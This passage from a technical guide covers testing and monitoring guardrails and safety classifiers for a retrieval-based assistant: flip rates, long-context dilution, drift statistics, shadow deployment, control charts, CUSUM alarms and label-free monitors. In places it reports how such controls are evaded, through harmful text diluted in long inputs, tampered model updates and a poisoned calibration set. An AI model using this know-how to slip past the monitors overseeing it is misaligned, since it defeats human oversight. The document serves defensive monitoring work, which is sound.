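Here $n$ is the number of items tested, and $n_{\text{flipped}}$ is the number whose verdict changes when retrieved documents accompany them. An operator can calculate this without labels, but with labels can also separate flips that correct a mistake from those that create one.

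In the experiment with five guardrail models described in the opening section, harmless Wikipedia passages flipped 10.9 per cent of verdicts on harmful queries and 8.4 per cent of verdicts on answers. Most of the flips on queries were for the worse, and the share of harmful queries the guardrails missed rose by about 7 percentage points. The researchers labelled 150 of the flips on answers by hand and found that 64 per cent were for the worse.

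They also tested 1,569 harmless queries chosen to sound dangerous. About 14 per cent of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of the flips were for the worse, so wrong blocks became less common overall. The researchers suggest that harmless documents push guardrails towards a verdict of "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless queries but less accurate on harmful ones. A team that tested only harmless queries would therefore record an improvement even as the guardrail caught fewer harmful ones.

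Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips on queries for three of the five models, but for four of the five it increased the share of flips that were for the worse.

Tests of newer guardrails found larger losses with longer texts. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful requests and answers inside Wikipedia text that other guardrails had screened as harmless. They tested 13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. The average catch rate fell from 76 per cent at about 250 words to 25 per cent at about 32,000 words. The decline varied greatly between models:

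| Guardrail | Catch rate, 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92% | 89% | 87% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 78% | 69% | 37% | 17% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0.1% |

Some models also stopped giving usable verdicts. At 32,000 words, about 40 per cent of WildGuard's outputs and 36 per cent of NemotronGuardV3's were unreadable. The researchers counted these outputs as errors, but a live system that fails open would let the items through.

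To test whether length alone caused the drop, Chen and colleagues filled other long texts with repeated copies of the harmful item. The catch rate then fell only from 85 to 68 per cent, so most of the earlier drop came from harmless text diluting the harmful item. When they hid the harmless text, the catch rate of six models rose from 48 to 70 per cent.

She and colleagues found that going from one document to ten added few flips for most models. The two results are compatible because ten documents of the minimum size total fewer than 2,000 words, and several models in the table lost most of their catch rate beyond that length. Llama Guard 4 was also the most sensitive to the number of documents in their tests.

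Test items should therefore be as long as the inputs the guardrail receives in production. Suppose the invented assistant's passages average 200 words and a guardrail checks the assembled prompt. Raising the number of passages from 5 to 20 would increase the retrieved text from 1,000 to 4,000 words. If the guardrail behaved like NemotronGuardV3, its catch rate would fall from 69 to 37 per cent, even though the guardrail itself had not changed. Checking each passage separately avoids much of this dilution, but it can miss an instruction split between two passages.

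### Comparing outcomes between versions

Flip rate compares one version of a guardrail across two contexts. The behavioural drift statistic from *RADE*, $D$, is the share of requests whose outcome type changes between two versions of the whole system.

$D$ can reveal changes that don't affect the catch rate. Suppose the invented filter catches 270 of the 300 harmful emails both before and after an update. The new version misses 20 that the old one caught, and catches 20 that the old one missed. The catch rate is 90 per cent both times, but $D$ is 40 out of 300, or 13 per cent. If most of the newly missed emails are fake bank account notices, the update has made the company less safe.

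$D$ misses any change that leaves the outcome type the same. If both versions answer a question but the new answer includes a confidential price, $D$ is zero for that request. It is also zero if two versions of a sanitizer both rewrite an email but the new one removes the wrong line. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the content as well. $D$ also can't reveal an attack that both versions miss, because the outcome hasn't changed.

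Random variation can raise $D$ without any update. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts on several Claude models, three to five times each, and some prompts produced responses that passed every check in one run and failed in another. One database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 and failed a security test the next day. They suspected an unannounced change by the supplier, but a single failure could also be chance. An operator can estimate this variation by running the old version twice and calculating $D$ between the two runs.

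On their prompts, database and authentication code stayed fairly stable across models, while structured outputs changed much more. One overall score could have hidden this difference, so results should also be kept separate by type of task. The researchers suggest a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, but they chose their own thresholds by intuition and say that the right number of repeated runs is an open question.

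Some guardrails are especially vulnerable to model updates because they use the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as input. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested a small classifier of this kind. The researchers set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then replaced the main model without changing the classifier or its threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, even though the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before.

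Rerunning stored harmless prompts was a good way to detect damaged classifiers. In the first group of updates, a check based on changes in the prompts' scores flagged 92 per cent of the damaged classifiers and correctly cleared 90 per cent of the others. A check of the ranking flagged only 2 per cent of the damaged ones.

Testing with only harmless prompts can miss deliberate tampering with the model. In the same study, a simulated attacker who controlled the update weakened detection of one category of harm without setting off either check. A later test with known harmful prompts from all three targeted categories detected the change. Operators should therefore keep harmful test prompts for every category they care about, even when harmless ones are easier to collect.

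### Running old and new versions side by side

Seeded sets contain only the cases that someone thought to include. An operator can run a new version in shadow mode to see how it handles ordinary traffic. The new version receives the same live inputs as the current one, and the system logs its verdicts without acting on them.

*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco tests changes to guardrails used by its customers. Cisco never edits a released guardrail. It installs each new version next to the old one, first outside production, and tests it on stored prompts. Security analysts and the engineers responsible for the model then review the cases where the two versions give different results. After they fix any problems, the new version runs in shadow mode, and customers move to it gradually. The process takes days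 or weeks for a new model. Promotion depends on changes in the false-positive rate, the catch rate and the share of items flagged.

The paper describes a working system but does not report how many regressions it caught, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is effective. The value of reviewing disagreements can be seen in an example, however. Suppose the hypothetical operator runs a new email filter in shadow mode on a day with 200 harmful passages:

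| Invented email class, one day | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both versions block | 140 | 380 | 520 |
| Only the old version blocks | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Only the new version blocks | 5 | 56 | 61 |

The old filter blocks 578 passages a day and the new one 581, so the totals don't reveal a problem. But reviewers who read the 119 passages on which the filters disagree would find that the new filter misses 40 attacks the old one blocked and blocks only 5 that the old one missed, so it catches 35 fewer attacks a day. They don't need to search the roughly 39,000 passages that both filters passed, because an attack missed by both doesn't affect the difference.

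For the same reason, the comparison doesn't give the catch rate of either filter. The comparison is also harder when a change affects later steps. A new main model writes different answers and proposes different tool calls, so the shadow system has to run the rest of the pipeline without executing the tool calls. This costs more and puts a second copy of users' data through the system. Where Cisco can't use customers' prompts, it compares versions on synthetic or previously collected ones.

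### Which tests each change needs

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests automatically after any change to the model version, the prompt template or the ranking algorithm, and after major updates to the documents. The tests check for breaches such as weaker refusals or new leaks, and don't require identical wording. The list omits parsers and software frameworks, although both can prevent a guardrail from receiving the content it should check.

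| Change | Seeded tests to run | Results to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Files of every type, with canaries in the body, notes, comments, hidden sheets and images | Whether each canary reaches the sanitizer, and whether it remains in the prompt |
| Ranking or embedding model | Fixed questions that should retrieve seeded documents, and labelled passages at the current threshold | Share of harmful documents that reach the filter and the model, and both error rates |
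| Prompt | Complete questions, including some that invite a forbidden tool call, with several runs of each | Rejections at each check, forbidden calls that pass, and supported coverage |
| Main model or guardrail model | The full harmful and harmless sets, at realistic lengths and with retrieved text around them | Catch rate, false-positive rate, flip rate and $D$ |
| Framework | A canary in every field and stream, a certain detection for each guardrail, and a forced error | Whether each control sees the canary, whether it acts, and what happens when it fails |

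A single update can fall into several rows. NVIDIA's version 0.24.1, for example, fixes the framework so that it can read responses from a guardrail model called Nemotron 3.5. An operator who switches guardrail models should run the framework tests too, because a better detector is useless if the framework can't read its output.

Changes to documents need tests even when the software stays the same. After connecting a new mailbox, the operator should place a canary in it and confirm that the canary arrives with the right source class and reaches the email filter.

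### How many tests are enough

Suppose a control stops every one of 300 harmful test items. Its true miss rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the miss rate is $m$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ tests is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

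For 300 tests, $m$ is 0.99 per cent.

| Tests without a miss | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

On a day with 200 harmful emails, a miss rate of 1 per cent would mean two missed attacks. The limit also applies to the group the tests represent. If the 300 items are split evenly among email, web and internal pages, each type has only 100 tests, so its limit is 3 per cent.

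A filter that judges meaning will usually miss some items. If the invented email filter catches 270 of 300 test emails, its estimated catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 86 to 93 per cent. Its daily set of 20 emails is much too small to detect a decline of a few percentage points, but large enough to show that the filter has stopped working. A single well-placed canary is enough to detect a broken connection like the one in NeMo Guardrails.

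The calculation assumes that the items are a fair sample of the attacks the control will face. Three hundred copies of one fraudulent email that differ only in the supplier name may be little more than one test. Attackers will also keep using a wording once they find that it passes the filter, so the miss rate for their emails may be close to 100 per cent.

### When test sets go stale

A test set can become less useful even if nobody changes it, because guardrail developers may train on public test items. This happened with the detector that scored 95 per cent on a benchmark it had partly trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) evaluated ten guardrail models and reported a 57.2 per cent drop in performance on newly written prompts. The paper suggests that the models had seen public test data in training, but the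 drop alone doesn't prove this, since the new prompts may also have been harder.

Private test sets can have a similar problem. If engineers add a rule for every test item that the filter misses, its score will approach 100 per cent, while its performance on new attacks may hardly improve. The people who tune the filter should therefore not see all the test items.

Attacks, ordinary traffic and ideas of what counts as harmful also change. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out that software libraries have version numbers and retirement notices, but safety benchmarks have no comparable system for telling users that a test is out of date. They interviewed five people who had built such benchmarks. Those in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations and relied instead on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attacks by testers.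 Five interviews are too few to describe the whole industry, but the same sources are a natural choice for updating a private test set.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guardrail that its operators test in this way. They used real traffic to build test sets for six new threats, added a few harmless examples where the traffic did not contain enough, and kept the test items separate from the training data. After each round of updates, they also ran six public benchmarks to check that adapting the guardrail to new threats had not weakened it elsewhere.

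*RADE* similarly recommends testing each update on a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set makes results comparable over time, while the fresh set shows how the system handles current conditions. Suppose the hypothetical email filter still catches 90 per cent of its permanent set but only 65 per cent of attacks collected last month. The filter probably hasn't changed, but it no longer protects the company as well as it did at launch. Reporting only the permanent set would hide this decline.

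Replacing old test items with new ones could change the catch rate by making the set harder or easier. When the operator retires part of a set, they should therefore run the same version of the filter on both the old and the new set, so that later results have a baseline. Each result also needs the test set version, just as each live record needs the guardrail version.

Access to stored test items should also be restricted. Some teams use harmless items to reset a guardrail's threshold after an update, and an attacker who can add to that collection can raise the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, researchers replaced 10 items in a 1,000-item collection with high-scoring harmful prompts. After the reset, the guardrail flagged at most 1.7 per cent of harmful prompts. Changes to a test set should therefore go through the same review as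 changes to the guardrail.

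## Setting alarms that separate drift from noise

A filter that catches 90 per cent of attacks may miss 6 of 100 seeded tests one day and 14 the next, even if its performance hasn't changed. A team that investigates every bad day will soon ignore alarms, but waiting for certainty may leave a weakened filter in place for weeks. The operator can calculate an alarm rule's false alarm rate and detection delay before choosing it.

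Suppose the operator of the invented assistant raises its daily email tests from 20 attacks to 100, drawn at random from a large pool, and the filter normally misses 10. Because the draw is random, the number of misses can vary from day to day even if the filter hasn't changed. If the same 100 attacks ran every day through a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same email, the count would never vary, and one extra miss would show that something had changed.

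### Choosing a baseline

The baseline, the period that defines normal behaviour, should start only after the control has passed its approval tests, so that it doesn't already include a fault. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an extreme example of a faulty baseline in long dialogues with language models. The decline began at the first turn, before any reference period, even in the dialogues meant to define normal behaviour. For one metric, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5 per cent. The other metrics detected at most 11 per cent of the planned changes within 33 turns.

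NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts*, a guide for health-care teams, calls for at least 20 data points in its most common type of chart. It advises freezing the baseline only if those points show no sign of an unusual change. For the invented assistant, four full weeks without a release or an incident would give 28 daily points and include each day of the week four times.

Freezing the limits matters because recalculating them with new data can hide a change, such as a weakening guardrail. In a teaching example from NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), a clinic has an average of 20 missed appointments before it starts sending text reminders. When an analyst adds the first seven points from the reminder trial and recalculates, the average drops to 18.9 and the chart shows no significant change. When the limits are locked at the end of the original period, the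 chart shows the improvement.

### Allowing for weekly patterns

The operator can run the same number of seeded tests every day, but live counts vary over the working week. If the invented assistant handled a tenth as much email at weekends, its daily email blocks would drop from 578 to about 58. Dividing blocks by the number of passages examined corrects for volume, but not for a different mix, such as more newsletters and fewer messages from suppliers. NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend separate charts where the days really differ.

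Public health agencies have tested ways to separate real changes from noise in disease surveillance, where software flags unusual daily numbers of patients. In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009) added artificial cases to real records and kept the alert rate at 1 per cent. In data from military clinics, which have few visits at weekends, the original method detected the added cases 40.6 per cent of the time. Four changes raised this to 82.0 per cent: adjusting for total visits, setting a higher minimum for the standard deviation, lengthening the baseline from 7 to 28 days, and separating weekdays from weekends.

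The separation contributed only the last 2.6 points. In emergency department data, which hardly varied by day of the week, it lowered detection from 64.8 to 62.1 per cent because each baseline had to use older data. Operators should therefore check for a weekly pattern before splitting the data. Public holidays may belong with the weekends, as they did for the military clinics.

### A control chart for seeded tests

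A control chart compares each day's result with limits around the baseline. For a proportion, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the usual limits as

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the normal miss rate and $n$ is the number of tests. With $p = 0.10$ and $n = 100$, the limits are 1 and 19 misses, so the upper alarm sounds at 20.

If the filter still misses 10 per cent of attacks, the chance of 20 or more misses in a day is about 0.2 per cent, so a false alarm occurs about once every 505 days on average. If its miss rate rises to 15 per cent, the daily chance of an alarm is 10.7 per cent, and the average wait for one is about nine days. About one time in twenty, the wait exceeds 26 days.

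The chart is slow to detect drift because it checks each day's count separately. Counts of 16, 17 and 15 on successive days raise no alarm, although three such days in a row would be unusual for a healthy filter.

### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total of the excess. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the version that looks for a rise, which in the notation of this example is

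$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of misses on day $t$, and $C$ starts at zero. The reference value $k$ is usually halfway between the normal count and the count the operator wants to detect, which is 12.5 for a rise from 10 to 15. Days with fewer than 12.5 misses reduce $C_t$, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, here 9.

Suppose the filter weakens on the third day of this invented record:

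| Day | Misses | Change in total | CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 11 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 17 | +4.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 13 | +0.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 16 | +3.5 | 10.0, alarm |

No day comes near 20 misses, but the total passes 9 on the fourth day after the change. The last time the total was zero also gives an estimate of when the problem began, here day 3.

The average results of the two rules are:

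| Misses per 100 tests | Alarm at 20 misses | CUSUM, 12.5 and 9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10, normal | False alarm every 505 days | False alarm every 470 days |
| 12 | 68 days to alarm | About 25 days to alarm |
| 15 | 9 days to alarm | About 4 days to alarm |
| 30 | 1 day to alarm | 1 day to alarm |

CUSUM halves the delay in detecting a moderate decline, with only slightly more false alarms. It has no advantage when a filter suddenly fails, and its running total is harder to explain to a manager than a count of misses. Bourazas notes that many users run both charts. In this example, running both would give a false alarm at most about once every 240 days.

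The CUSUM false-alarm figure depends on the approximation. A common formula assumes that daily counts follow a normal distribution:

$$\text{days between false alarms} \approx \frac{e^{a} - a - 1}{2k'^2}, \qquad a = 2k'(h' + 1.166)$$

In this formula, $k'$ is the distance from the normal count to the reference value, in standard deviations, and $h'$ is the threshold in the same units. The standard deviation is 3 misses, so $k' = 2.5/3$ and $h' = 3$. The formula then gives about 740 days. The table's figure of 470 days comes from the binomial distribution, which fits counts out of 100 better because high counts are somewhat more common than a normal curve predicts.

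All these figures assume that the normal miss rate is known exactly, but the estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points after 7 days of tests and still about 0.6 after 28. If the baseline is 10 misses a day and the true normal rate is 11, the 20-miss rule gives a false alarm about every 170 days instead of every 505.

The figures also depend on the days being independent. Bourazas shows that a moderate correlation between successive observations (0.5) can shorten the time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Live block counts are vulnerable to this because a phishing campaign lasts for days. Seeded tests are mostly unaffected if they use a fresh random draw each day. The usual remedy is to model the normal pattern and apply CUSUM to the differences between the observed and predicted counts.

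An average of 505 days before a false alarm still leaves about an even chance of one within the first year. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, therefore choose the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. They simulate many runs in which nothing has changed, record the highest CUSUM total in each, and set the threshold so that only the chosen share of runs exceeds it. An operator can do the same with seeded tests and, for example, accept a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm per quarter.

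### Restarting after an approved change

A frozen baseline eventually goes out of date. Suppose a new email filter misses only 5 attacks in 100, but the operator leaves the alarm set at the old level of 20. If misses then tripled to 15, the control chart would take about nine days to signal the change.

NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend recalculating the limits when the data show a significant change, the team can identify its cause, and the change has lasted. They warn against recalculating after only a few points, since limits based on four observations can make ordinary variation look like a problem.

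For a guardrail, these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a faulty release can meet all of them. For example, a parser upgrade might raise misses from 10 to 14 a day. The increase is significant, has a known cause, and continues for a month. If software then recalculates the limits automatically, the extra misses caused by the fault become part of the baseline, which rises to 14, and the alarm level moves from 20 to 25.

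The operator therefore needs separate evidence that the new level is acceptable. Approving the parser because it handles tables better doesn't mean accepting four more missed attacks. Someone responsible for the policy should compare the labelled tests from before and after the change and explicitly accept any loss.

The operator should keep the old limits while new data accumulate if a change isn't meant to affect the miss rate. If the change is meant to lower it, the operator can set provisional limits from the approval test. With an approved rate of 5 misses, the formula sets the alarm at 12. After at least 20 days without an unexplained signal, the operator can freeze a new baseline and store it with the release number, keeping the old one for comparison. The operator also needs a new baseline when the judge version changes.

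### Why alarms must cover falls

Security teams often look only for increases. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected* describes a rule, no longer updated, for logs from Amazon's Bedrock guardrails. Every 10 minutes, the rule checks the past hour and raises an alert if one user has more than five high-confidence blocks. This is a reasonable way to find someone who keeps probing the system. But if the guardrail stops working, blocks fall to zero and the rule never fires. The rule also counts only items with the action "BLOCKED", so it would not fire if someone switched the guardrail to observe-only mode.

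A matching alarm for too few blocks requires an expected count. The invented email filter blocks about 24 passages an hour on average, but far fewer at night. The operator could raise an alarm when the filter blocks nothing over a period in which the baseline predicts 10 blocks. If blocks occur independently, the chance of a healthy system blocking nothing in such a period is about 1 in 22,000. After blocking stops, the alarm might take less than half an hour to go off at midday and several hours at night.

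Fewer misses on seeded tests deserve attention too. The filter may have improved, but it may also have started to block nearly everything, or an engineer may have tuned it on the test items. The lower limit of the control chart is little help here. Even if misses halve to 5 a day, the chart would take about 170 days on average to record a day with none. A second CUSUM can add up shortfalls instead:

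$$D_t = \max(0,\; D_{t-1} + 7.5 - x_t)$$

With a threshold of 9, it detects the same fall in about four days. Running both sums gives a false alarm roughly every 400 days, compared with 470 for the upward sum alone. When the downward alarm sounds, the first thing to check is the false-positive rate.

### Rare events and small source classes

Small samples make any alarm worse. Suppose the operator adds a new source class and tests it with only 10 attacks a day, of which the filter normally misses one. An alarm set at five misses goes off falsely about every 610 days, similar to the rule for 100 tests, but takes about 100 days to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 15 per cent, compared with nine days under that rule. Lowering the threshold to four misses shortens the detection time to 20 days but produces a false alarm every 78 days.

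Hubig and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated worse performance in hospitals with seven relevant patients a year. Most of the charts raised no alarm within the year.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on monitoring online services, suggests artificial traffic, longer time windows, or pooling small services. Seeded tests are artificial traffic, and the operator can run 100 a day for a source class that receives only 50 real passages. Pooling is riskier because it can delay detection. If the new class contributed 10 of 110 tests and its filter failed completely, total misses would rise from about 11 to 20, and the control chart could easily take a day or two to signal the change. Google recommends combining services that are likely to fail together, such as those that share a database. For guardrails, these would be source classes that use the same parser and filter.

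Some live events are too rare to chart. If the policy check on a seldom-used tool rejects one payload a week on average, two weeks without a rejection will occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time. Chance becomes a very unlikely explanation only after about seven weeks without a rejection. A single seeded payload that the check should reject can show within a minute whether the check still works.

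Events that normally never happen create the opposite problem. Tokars and colleagues point out that a baseline of all zeros has a standard deviation of zero. If software substitutes a minimum of 0.2, one event is five standard deviations above normal and triggers a top-level alert. Alerting on a single event may be a nuisance for a common illness, but it is the right response when an access filter returns a forbidden salary file. For fixed rules that should never fail, the operator can skip the statistics and investigate every failure.

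### The cost of watching many metrics

A team that tracks eight metrics for each of four source classes, counting "unknown" as a class, has 32 charts. If the charts are independent and each gives a false alarm every 505 days on average, the team receives one about every 16 days.

Stricter limits reduce false alarms but delay detection. If all 32 charts behaved like the seeded test and the alarm threshold rose from 20 misses to 23, false alarms across all of them would drop to about one every nine months. The average time to detect a rise to 15 misses would grow from 9 days to 45.

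It is often better to confirm an alarm with new data. After an alarm on the email filter, the operator could immediately run 300 fresh attacks, expecting 30 misses if nothing has changed and 45 if the miss rate is 15 per cent. If 38 or more misses counted as confirmation, the operator would dismiss about 92 per cent of false alarms and about 11 per cent of real ones. After a dismissal, the daily CUSUM should keep running in case the alarm was real.

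Extra rules on one chart add false alarms in the same way. NCSS's *P Charts* warns that using several tests for suspicious patterns, such as runs of points on one side of the average, makes the time between false alarms very short. Checking too often also adds false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested a common method that compares a rolling window with the baseline after every new observation, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This method gave a false alarm on 75 per cent of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67 per cent in the other. Some of its apparent detections came before the change. A method designed for repeated checking kept false alarms to 3 per cent and still detected most of the changes.

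A single fault, such as a broken parser, may change screening coverage, text length and block rate on the same morning. Software should group the resulting alarms into one incident, since several related changes are stronger evidence than one. Google separates alarms that need an immediate response from tickets for the next working day. A seeded forbidden file that gets through needs an immediate response, while a small change in citation coverage can be a ticket.

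### Monitoring errors without labels

Seeded tests contain only known attacks, and labelling live traffic takes time. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) instead use a probe, a small statistical model, to estimate the errors of a safety classifier that checks pairs of prompts and answers. The probe uses the classifier's internal activations to estimate the probability that each verdict disagrees with the operator's policy.

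The system uses separate probes for passed and blocked items because errors among passed items are violations the classifier missed, while errors among blocked items are acceptable content. Both probes learn from examples that a language-model judge has labelled under the policy. If a probe estimates that the classifier's verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

This increased agreement with the policy in all six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets. It caught between 29 and 81 per cent of the violations that the classifiers had missed. Separate probes did better than one shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons.

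A CUSUM monitor uses the same estimates and needs no labels for live traffic. It counts verdicts whose estimated probability of being correct is below 0.5 and those below 0.95, separately for passed and blocked items. It raises an alarm when any of these four counts stays above its reference rate for long enough. Because the monitor examines passed items, it can respond to missed harm even when the block rate doesn't change.

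Sandoval and Topcu tested detection on one classifier, Llama Guard 3. They simulated attack campaigns from ten categories of harm absent from the probes' training data, running each campaign ten times. After 2,000 ordinary items, the campaign's share of items rose steadily from zero to 30 per cent over the next 19,000. The monitor detected all ten campaigns in every run, at a median attack rate of 11.5 per cent. On this schedule, that is about 7,300 items into the rise, of which roughly 420 were from the campaign. Every first alarm came from the counts for passed items. In two further campaigns, built from harmless items that the classifier wrongly blocked, every first alarm came from the counts for blocked items.

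The monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. The 90 runs reused one stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 independent samples. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores with a reference, detected all 100 campaign runs too. Its median detection was slightly later, at 13.4 per cent, but it gave no false alarms in the same 90 runs. For an operator who only wants an alarm, the simpler monitor may be the better choice.

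The probes are more useful for repair. After an alarm, the operator labels 300 new items, retrains the probes, and tests each update on another 300 labels, making up to four attempts. An update passes if its catch rate is no more than 5 percentage points below the pre-drift level and its false-positive rate is no more than 5 points above. Retraining the probes produced a passing update in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used across all 100 episodes was 600. The other 21 episodes used all 1,500 labels allowed without a passing update, and the operator would then retrain the classifier itself.

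The figure of 79 overstates how much the updates helped. The catch rate rose in only 44 of the 79 repairs, was unchanged in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 points. Each measurement also had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the permitted loss.

The probes need access to the classifier's internals, which rules out most hosted guardrails. Probes that used only the classifier's score caught far fewer of the missed violations. The drift was simulated, with one campaign at a time on a fixed schedule, and the data were single exchanges in English, not retrieved passages. The attack rates were also high. A rate of 11.5 per cent would mean 4,600 harmful passages a day in the invented email class, where even the phishing campaign produces only 200.

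### Fixed floors and moving baselines

Some monitoring software avoids outdated baselines by recalculating them continuously, for instance from the past 28 days. This suits live traffic that changes for harmless reasons. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or face inputs that adapt to them. But a moving baseline can hide a slow decline. Suppose the invented email filter misses one more attack per 100 each month:

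| Time since launch | Misses per 100 tests | Catch rate | Alarm level, frozen baseline | Alarm level, moving baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Launch | 10 | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| 3 months | 13 | 87% | 20 | 23 |
| 6 months | 16 | 84% | 20 | 27 |
| 12 months | 22 | 78% | 20 | 34 |

The moving average trails the current rate by only about half a miss, so misses more than double without reaching the alarm level. A CUSUM with the frozen baseline would very probably raise an alarm within three months. Tokars and colleagues leave the two most recent days out of their moving baseline so that the start of an outbreak doesn't contaminate it. That helps detect a sudden rise but does almost nothing to help detect a decline that lasts a year.

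Sandoval and Topcu's longer experiments show how a baseline can absorb attacks. They ran five chains of campaigns, and after each successful repair they added the latest type of attack to the reference traffic. Two chains ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. By then, attacks made up 54 per cent of the reference traffic in one chain and 43 per cent in the other. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether those final campaigns had done harm. The catch rate after each repair also became the standard for the next repair. With a permitted loss of 5 points each time, four repairs could in principle lower the standard by 20 points.

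An operator might set a fixed floor that requires an email filter to catch at least 85 per cent of seeded attacks, regardless of its catch rate last month. The company should base the floor on how much harm it is willing to risk, and changing the floor should require the same approval as changing the policy. But a floor alone reacts too late when a good filter gets worse. If the catch rate falls from 97 to 86 per cent, misses rise from 3 to 14 per 100 attacks while the catch rate stays above the floor.

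Operators also need enough data to judge whether a filter meets its floor. A filter with a true catch rate of 88 per cent meets an 85 per cent floor, but with 100 test attacks a day, it would catch fewer than 85 on about one day in seven. Over 28 days and 2,800 tests, the standard error is only 0.6 points, so the operator can judge the filter much more reliably.

Statistical methods can reduce the work of labeling live traffic by hand. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes monitors that combine a few human labels with many automated ones and raise an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the error rate passes a limit fixed in advance. If each batch has enough labels, the chance of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen level no matter how often the operator checks. This caution delays alarms. In a simulation in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring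 of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a model's error rate passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method at about step 530.

For controls with plenty of traffic, Google's method responds much faster. It turns a fixed target into an "error budget", the number of failures allowed over a period. The invented assistant handles 6 million passages in 30 days, so a target of screening 99.9 per cent would allow 6,000 to go unscreened. Google suggests an urgent alarm when 2 per cent of the budget is used within an hour, which here is 120 passages. With even traffic, the alarm would sound about 22 minutes after 4 per cent of passages began to time out, as in the earlier example. Google also requires a high failure rate over the latest five minutes, so that the alarm stops soon after the repair.

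The hypothetical operator would therefore use a fixed floor to decide when the email filter is no longer acceptable, and a frozen baseline to detect decline before it reaches that floor. Moving baselines are best kept for live counts, such as blocked emails, where seeded tests can show whether a new normal level is safe.

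## Finding the cause of an alarm and restoring the control

An alarm shows that a measurement has changed. The cause could be the control, the traffic, new attacks or the measurement itself. Suppose the operator of the invented assistant installs a release on a Saturday that includes a new version of the email parser. The operator also reprocesses the past 30 days of email with the new parser so that all recent messages in the index have the same format. On Monday the filter blocks 578 email passages, the same number as before the release, but it catches only 50 of the day's 100 seeded attacks instead of the usual 90. The 50 misses are far above the alarm level of 20.

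The tests detect the problem only because the operator re-parses the seeded emails every day. If the index had kept the old parser's versions, the filter would still be catching about 90 of them.

### Restrictions while the cause is unknown

Finding the cause may take days, and attacks get through in the meantime. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to ignore the instinct to look for a root cause first in a major outage. They should limit the damage, if necessary by disabling parts of the system, and preserve the logs for later. An industry guide, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), adds that responders should copy the state of the vector database, which holds the indexed passages, before they contain the incident. Its suggestions for containment include quarantining a data source, disabling tools, applying stricter filters and adding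 human review. For the invented assistant, the choices are:

| Restriction | Daily cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude email from search | A fifth of all retrieved passages | Copies of the emails are also in a shared drive |
| Disable tools that send anything outside the company | 300 calls | The harm comes from a false answer, with no tool call |
| Require approval for those calls | 300 extra decisions | The approver stops reading the requests |
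| Lower the filter's threshold until it wrongly alters 3% of harmless email | About 1,200 damaged passages, up from 400 | The filter never receives the harmful text |

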